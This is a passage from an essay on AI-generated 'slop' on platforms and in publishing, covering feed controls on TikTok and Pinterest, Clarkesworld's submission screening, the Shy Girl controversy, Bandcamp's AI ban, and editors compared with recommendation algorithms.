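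Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* provides some evidence of what people get by default. Kapwing's researchers opened a new TikTok account and judged 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, to be AI slop. The same test on YouTube Shorts gave 104, or 21%. Search Engine Journal points out that the TikTok figure comes from a single account and that Kapwing has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells video-editing software. Another new account might have been shown a different mix.

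A control over AI content can remove only what the platform detects. Suppose a feed contains 59 AI videos and 41 others, and the software identifies 80% of the AI videos. If a user chose to see no AI videos, the control would remove about 47 and leave about 12. Those would still make up about 22% of the remaining feed, and they would be the ones hardest to recognise as AI.

TikTok's control also treats AI as a topic, which is a problem. ETCentric's *TikTok Testing User-Controlled Feed Filter for GenAI Content* cites TechCrunch's observation that many people use AI to make visuals for posts about something else, such as history or celebrities. A viewer might be happy with an AI reconstruction of Pompeii but object to an AI doctor, and one setting covers both.

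Figures on how many people use these controls are hard to find. The number may be small, judging by YouTube, where only 56% of people knew about the "Not interested" button even though it is in a menu attached to every recommended video. Pinterest's and TikTok's controls are in the settings, where people have less reason to look. Kaplan and colleagues' method would be a good way to test whether the controls work. Researchers could copy an account, ask for less AI content on the copy, and count the AI videos among the next 200 shown to each account.

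### Feeds that people build

Audiences may now have more say than they ever had with broadcasting. A television viewer in 1975 could change the channel, switch off or write a letter, but she couldn't adjust the schedule for herself. Broadcasters used the viewing habits of a sample of households to estimate what people wanted.

Some services give users more control than buttons do. On Bluesky, a social network, users can build feeds with their own rules, and other people can subscribe to them. Recommenders that use language models could also take instructions in ordinary sentences, such as "AI pictures of ancient cities are fine, but I want medical advice from real doctors", a combination that no slider offers. Viewers could use such sentences to explain their reasons, which skipping doesn't reveal, and to ask for things they have never seen. Mozilla similarly advised YouTube to label buttons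 with their effects, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic".

Tools that let people control their feeds are the best reply to worries about recommenders, and they could mean that the people who use them do the picking again. It is unclear how many people would use them. Mozilla's study was an unusually favourable test, because its participants had volunteered for research on unwanted recommendations and most of them had an extra button on every video. Only 6,147 of the 22,722 rejected anything, which is about a third if we leave out the roughly one in six who didn't have the button. They rejected 30,314 videos out of 568 million recommendations, or about one in 19,000.

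People may use feedback rarely because they are content with what they get, but some of Mozilla's participants said it was because nothing changed when they complained. Usage figures look the same whether people are satisfied or resigned, so a platform that counts silence as approval will overlook those who have given up. It would learn more by switching the AI setting to "less" for a random group of people and seeing how many turned it back up.

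Feedback can matter even when people rarely give it. Pressing "Not interested" on TikTok counted for more than watching the whole video, so a few presses can have a large effect if the company gives them enough weight. One person can also build a feed that serves thousands of subscribers who would never build their own. Most of them would be relying on someone else's judgement about what is worth seeing, but they would at least have chosen whose judgement to follow.

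### When leaving changes a product

These changes came mostly from voice. Bits of Freedom used a forceful form of it, a lawsuit, and the resulting order has kept Meta's new design in place only in the Netherlands. Pinterest introduced its control after some users complained that AI images had become overwhelming. Spotify's filter comes closest to an effect of exit, because the company studied which songs people skipped, but it also used complaints, and people who skip a song are still using Spotify.

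None of this shows that people closing their accounts have forced a company to change an AI product. Pinterest's managers may have feared that users would leave, since, as Hirschman thought, complaints carry more weight when the people making them can do so.

If Kapwing's figures are roughly right, a new viewer who moved from TikTok to YouTube Shorts would see about a third as much slop. But she would lose the accounts she followed and a feed that had adapted to her. If most services fill up with similar material, she would be like Hirschman's customers, who move from one disappointing firm to the next while each firm's sales stay the same. Companies could learn more from departures if they asked people closing an account whether AI content was the reason, and published the answers.

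## Editors and publishers who choose with reasons

A company can ask departing customers why they left, but most people who pass over a song or a book couldn't say why. An editor is expected to be able to explain a choice. Editors, critics and curators who choose by standards they can state and defend are reflective selectors, and they can do several things that an audience picking among finished works can't.

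Diabolical Plots, a magazine of fantasy and science fiction, publishes unusually full figures on its submissions. It received 1,797 stories in July 2025. According to Steffen, in *Diabolical Plots Lineup Announcement! (from July 2025 Window)*, its editors rejected 1,676 of them in the first round and 55 in the final round, asked for rewrites of four and accepted 25. Authors withdrew most of the rest.

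The editors could have rejected everything, whereas half of every DarwinTunes batch bred however bad it was. Editors can also ask for changes, which combines rejecting with directing, as in the chains that produced the best drawings in Hu and colleagues' experiment. If nothing is good enough, they can pay someone to write what is missing. They are also accountable for the result, because readers know whose magazine it was.

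Editors' standards can also cover how a piece was written, and editors can disagree publicly about those standards. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, describes two decisions made less than two weeks apart. In August the Financial Times put a disclaimer on an opinion piece by a Harvard professor because he had used AI in a way that broke the paper's rules. The Wall Street Journal then defended a columnist's undisclosed use of AI on the grounds that the opinion was genuinely his.

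### Clarkesworld since 2023

Clarkesworld, an online science fiction magazine that Neil Clarke founded in 2006, pays 12 cents a word and normally accepts submissions all year. A 5,000-word story earns $600, which makes the magazine an obvious target for people trying to make money with a chatbot. Willison reports in *A Concerning Trend* that 38% of submissions in February 2023 were spam that led to bans. Clarke closed submissions that month. Other editors had told him that magazines with lower pay or short submission windows were having less trouble, which suggests that the spam had more to do with payment than with what readers wanted.

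The magazine reopened in March 2023 with a new process, which Clarke (2026), in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats*, and earlier posts on his blog, describes. It works like this:

1. A program that Clarke wrote checks every submission for signs of AI or plagiarism.
2. Ordinary submissions go to the magazine's first readers. Suspicious ones go to a separate queue that only Clarke reads.
3. If he is certain that a story is generated or plagiarised, he bans the author. If he is only 99% sure, he rejects the story and marks the author for closer attention next time.
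4. If the program was wrong, he moves the story back to the main queue. The magazine has gone on to publish some of these.

A false alarm therefore delays an honest writer by a few hours to a couple of weeks. If the program issued bans by itself and wrongly flagged 1% of honest stories, it would ban about 12 innocent writers a month, based on the 2025 average of 1,233 monthly submissions.

The program keeps suspicious stories away from everyone but Clarke, so that a surge doesn't stop the magazine. He says it isn't meant to save time, and it has added a lot to his own work. It seems to have served its purpose. Post Alley's *The Big Sort* (2024) reports that about half of the 1,500 to 2,500 stories arriving each month were AI-generated, and Clarke says the magazine has got through worse surges than the one that closed it. *How Clarkesworld Magazine has endured for two decades* (Liptak, 2026)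 reports that the magazine had published 241 issues by its 20th anniversary in October 2026.

Clarkesworld received 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting those that led to bans, and 179 of them reached a second round. The monthly average rose by about 130, and so did the monthly number of stories that Clarke suspected were AI-generated but couldn't be sure about. The number of other submissions must therefore have stayed nearly level, much like established authors' output on Amazon and non-AI uploads on Deezer. Clarke says none of the suspected stories had a chance of reaching the second round.

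Some people tell Clarke to judge AI stories on their merits. He replies that they are nowhere near good enough, and that the magazine has said it doesn't want them, just as it doesn't want mysteries or romances. The first reason could stop being true as models improve, but the second doesn't depend on quality. It directly challenges the premise that it doesn't matter who made a work. A subscriber who wants stories by people can't check each one herself, so she pays an editor partly to do it for her.

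### Who noticed "Shy Girl"

Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers, cancelled the American edition of Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* in March 2026 and withdrew the British one. Readers had raised the alarm about two months earlier.

Ballard published the book herself in February 2025. It collected about 4,900 ratings on the review site Goodreads, averaging 3.52 stars, and Hachette bought the North American rights in July, according to To Vima's *AI και λογοτεχνία* (2026). The British edition followed in November, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*.

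Early in 2026 a Reddit user asked in a forum for horror readers whether anyone else thought ChatGPT had written *Shy Girl*. The Indian Express' *How reader outrage forced Hachette to yank femgore novel ‘Shy Girl’* reports that the user claimed 12 years' experience as a book editor and listed suspicious features, such as descriptions that always came in threes. On 19 January the YouTube reviewer Frankie's Shelf posted a video of almost three hours about the book. The Tab's *‘My name is ruined’* (2026) credits the video with bringing the dispute to a much larger audience. He had counted 159 uses of the word "sharp" in 214 pages, many of them describing abstract things such as guilt. He also said that bad writing doesn't prove AI involvement, since people can be formulaic too.

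Some readers emailed Hachette. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the company acted only in March, a day after the New York Times brought it evidence. The New York Times had run several AI detectors, and the founder of the detection company Pangram estimated that AI had generated 78% of the text. Press accounts credit readers and the New York Times with the discovery, and mention no objection from a Hachette editor in the eight months since the purchase.

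Ballard denies using AI. The Daily Dot's *The book is dead* reproduces a comment she left on the video, saying that someone from her writing group had edited the self-published version and may have put parts of it through an AI tool. A detector's score can't settle that, because it doesn't show who used the tool. Counter Craft's *What It Means that Hachette Just Canceled an AI Novel* quotes the publisher's rule, which requires work to be original to its author and asks authors to disclose AI use.

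The case doesn't fully support either side of the argument about audience choice. Thousands of ratings hadn't exposed the problem and had probably helped the book get a contract. Professional editors then bought it. Readers noticed the problem and wrote down their reasons, so that others could check them against the text. They did what a reflective selector does, though it wasn't their job and, unlike Hachette, they couldn't withdraw the book.

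### Stories that got past editors

*Shy Girl* wasn't the only lapse. In May 2026 Granta, a leading literary magazine, published a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Defector's *The Written Word Is Having A Rough Week* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, then pointed to signs that a model had written the story. The Commonwealth Foundation began a review. Granta explained that it only copy-edits the stories the foundation selects, so readers who assumed its editors had chosen this one were wrong about who was responsible for it.

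Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn't It?* (2026) reports that an October article in The Atlantic suggested a Caine Prize-winning story was probably AI-written. In December The Martello Journal apologised in *We Got Hosed* (2026) for publishing a contributor's work that its editors, who looked into it after an anonymous tip, now believe was AI-generated. The contributor denies it, and the journal withheld the contributor's name because its editors aren't experts in detecting AI writing.

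These cases are failures, and editors' successes seldom make the news. Clarke has banned thousands of people, and Tobitt notes that commissioning editors sometimes catch fake journalists before publication. Sometimes editors catch them through payment rather than reading. The Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of one columnist only when an invoice arrived in a different name, and Wired had caught a supposed freelance writer in the same way. An editor who pays and corresponds with an author gets evidence that a reader with only the text lacks.

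An author's earlier acceptances can also mislead editors. *Our Heads Are Better Than AI* (2026), an open letter from the president of the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association, describes people who got an AI story into one magazine and used that credit to get into others. The association's own magazine was one of those they fooled. Suppose an editor who knows nothing about an author accepts 1 in 50 such stories, and an editor impressed by an earlier credit accepts 1 in 10. Someone who sends stories to 20 magazines would have a 33% chance of at least one acceptance without a credit and an 88% chance with one.

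When an editor relies on an earlier publication credit, the second acceptance is partly a copy of the first. American law reviews, the journals in which legal scholars publish, similarly depend on lower-ranked journals. In *Using Artificial Intelligence in the Law Review Submissions Process*, Simon counts this dependence among the flaws of the submissions system.

Watching for AI-generated submissions also takes time that editors would otherwise spend on stories. After Apex Magazine published an AI story by mistake, its editor-in-chief, Lesley Conner, wrote in the magazine's *Reality, Exhaustion, and AI* that for the first time in 15 years she had questioned whether the work was worth it. She resented feeling that she should treat every author as a suspect. Strange Horizons, another magazine in the field, has decided not to treat authors that way. Its editors trust their authors and look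 for writing they want to stand behind, and the magazine reports that they have never asked for proof.

### Bandcamp's rule

In January 2026, Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell recordings directly to listeners, banned music generated wholly or in substantial part by AI. It also banned using AI to imitate another artist. Listeners report music that sounds generated, Bandcamp's staff review the reports, and the company reserves the right to remove a recording on suspicion alone.

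This covers more than Deezer's automatic filter, which acts only on fully generated songs, but a person has to interpret the phrase "substantial part." If a singer writes the words and melody and uses AI to generate the band's parts, two reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether her album may stay.

Relying on reports also limits the ban to music that listeners recognise as AI-generated, and most people in Deezer's survey with Ipsos failed to recognise it. The more serious risk is that human musicians will be wrongly accused. Strange Horizons asks how a writer is supposed to prove that she didn't use AI, and a musician under suspicion has the same difficulty. Early recordings or project files would help if she has them and reviewers ask for them. Figures on how many removals Bandcamp has reversed would show how often it removes human musicians' work by mistake.

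Bandcamp's ban resembles an editor's judgement in that people apply a published standard, but it only excludes one kind of music. Customers still choose among the rest, with less to search through and some assurance about what they are buying.

### Editors compared with algorithms

Whether editors choose better than algorithms depends on what "better" means, and most tests measure clicks. In *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2024), Christian Peukert, Ananya Sen and Jörg Claussen describe a field experiment on a German news site, where some readers saw a story an editor had picked and others saw one an algorithm had picked for them personally. The algorithm got more clicks on average, but the editor did relatively better with readers the site had little data about.

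Part of the algorithm's lead comes from the set-up, in which it chooses for each reader and the editor fills one place on the page for everybody. The editor has to disappoint either the football fans or the opera fans, while an algorithm that knows readers' interests can please both. The editor's knowledge matters more when the algorithm has no data on the reader or the story is too new to have any clicks.

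The experiment therefore gives good evidence that software can beat editors at predicting what people will open. It doesn't show whose choices people were glad to have read, or which group knew more about the news a month later. To find out, a site could keep randomly assigning readers to the editor or the algorithm and, after a few weeks, ask them which stories had been worth their time. If the algorithm also did better on that measure, the case for editors would have to rest on what they do besides choosing stories.

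Later research gives editors only limited help. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 picked drawings as well as people did when both had a reference picture. In a study by DiStefano and colleagues (2025), students who judged GPT-3.5's design ideas accurately revised their own designs no better than poor judges did, and engineering and psychology students improved by similar amounts. But Youngblood and colleagues point out that the study measured revision, not selection. Accurate judges might still have been best at deciding which designs to build, which nobody in the study had to do.

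Youngblood and colleagues also report that people without expertise tend to judge AI tools haphazardly, generalizing from a single success or failure. An editor who reads hundreds of submissions a month has a much larger sample. Software may offer little help with judging, since 45% of the publications in one survey of tools for creative work dealt with generating ideas and only 18% with evaluating them.

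### Reading 300,000 books a month

Amazon would need about 1,875 full-time readers, each working about 160 hours a month, to spend an hour on each of the roughly 300,000 new ebooks it receives in a busy month. An 80,000-word novel takes about five hours and twenty minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so reading 300,000 of them in full would take about 10,000 readers.

Money isn't the main obstacle. At $25 an hour, the one-hour version would cost $7.5 million a month, or $25 a book, which authors could pay as a fee. The fee would discourage people who upload hundreds of titles, since an author at Amazon's current limit of two a week would owe $2,600 a year. It would also shut out some writers with no money, and many honest books never earn $25.

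The harder problem is that 1,875 readers don't share one standard, so nobody could defend all their decisions as Clarke can defend his. They would also still select too many books to be useful. If they passed about 1.2% of books, the share of submissions that reach Clarkesworld's second round, around 3,600 books a month would remain, or 120 a day.

Each editor has only ever handled a small part of that total. Clarkesworld reads about 1,200 submissions a month, and Uncanny Magazine received 2,800 in a single two-week window, according to Uncanny Magazine's *The Uncanny Valley*. It would take about 240 magazines with Clarkesworld's intake to read Amazon's monthly releases. That many could exist, and readers could choose among them. But most self-published authors never submit their books to an editor, so somebody would have to look for the good ones.

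### Software in front of the editor

Editors can save time by having a model sort submissions first. Angry Robot, a science fiction publisher that accepts manuscripts from writers without agents, planned to do this. According to Moher, who writes a newsletter about the field, the publisher hoped to answer authors much faster. The system "would have flagged" possible AI manuscripts for a person to consider fully, which is close to what Clarke's program does.

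A program that ranks manuscripts by quality determines which ones the editor sees. Suppose a publisher receives 1,000 manuscripts, and an editor who read them all would accept ten. She has time to read 100, so a model selects the 100 it rates highest. If these include six of the ten she would accept, she accepts those six and is pleased with the software, because she never sees the other four.

She could check by reading some of the 900 manuscripts the model left out. But only four of those are any good, so she would have to read about 180, on average, to find one, and she has time for only 100 in total. Clarke avoids this problem by reading every story his program flags, which he can manage because he runs a magazine, not a store.

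The four missing manuscripts would probably differ systematically from the other good ones. A model trained on what publishers have accepted before would tend to miss books unlike those. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 overrated drawings that GPT-5 had directed. If a ranking model similarly overrates prose like its own, it could rank AI manuscripts higher.

Simon argues for software because overloaded law-review editors already use shortcuts that may produce discriminatory results. A program could check for plagiarism, missing citations and formatting errors, leaving editors more time to read. That seems right for tasks with a definite answer. SFWA accepts that some magazines use detectors under human oversight, but insists that people must make the decisions. After the Commonwealth prize dispute, Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, issued a statement that quoted at length an analysis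 of the story by Claude, Anthropic's model. Readers did not learn from that analysis what Granta's editors thought of the story.

### The objections to gatekeepers

Editors have often kept out good writers, and sometimes whole groups of them. In *Just How White Is the Book Industry?* (2020), Richard Jean So and Gus Wezerek examined English-language fiction released by major American publishers from 1950 to 2018. Where they could identify the author's race, 95% of the books were by white writers. Readers couldn't correct this through their own choices, because they couldn't buy novels that no publisher had accepted. Editors could no doubt have given a reason for each rejection, but having a reason doesn't guarantee that it is good or that it is the real one.

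Self-publishing let writers bypass editors, and some found large audiences. Andy Weir put *The Martian* on his own website and then sold it as a cheap ebook before a major publisher bought it and Hollywood filmed it. Traditional publishers still pick up self-published novels, including a few in the sample studied by Chakrabarty and colleagues. In these cases, readers found the book first and editors followed. Hachette also followed readers when it took on *Shy Girl*, so relying on readers' choices isn't always the remedy.

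Clarkesworld was once an outsider. Clarke told Liptak that in 2006 established authors considered online publishing to be "for newbies" and expected pirates to steal their work. If everyone running the market had shared that opinion, his magazine would have had no place in it.

AI submissions make the exclusion worse. The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction closed its online submissions a few months after Clarkesworld did, and Wildhouse Publishing's *AI and Book Publishing* (2026) describes many more closures and a move towards sources that editors already trust. Unknown writers with good stories lose most from this. SFWA also warns against blacklisting writers by region, which may tempt some editors because the early waves of AI stories came mostly from outside the United States. A regional ban would be unfair to honest writers, and it wouldn't work, because Clarke now finds suspicious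 submissions more likely to come from the United States than from most other countries.

The last objection is that an editor is also an agenda setter. Readers of Clarkesworld choose among the stories Clarke accepted, and they know no more about the other 98 or 99% than Deezer's listeners know about hidden songs. The difference is that a rejected story can go to another magazine or to Amazon, and a dissatisfied reader can subscribe elsewhere.

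This protection depends on editors who judge differently. If each of 20 editors has a 10% chance of liking a strange but excellent story, and they decide independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one will take it. If all 20 share one taste, the chance is still 10%. The same arithmetic applies to the fraudulent author with a credit, so a field with many independent editors will publish more fakes as well as more unusual work. Editors who want the unusual work have to accept some fakes and correct them when someone notices.

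Even Clarke can't make all his standards public. He publishes his rule against AI writing, but he keeps the tests in his program secret because spammers would use them to avoid detection. A writer whose story the program delays can't find out what triggered it. She depends on one person having the time to read her story with an open mind.
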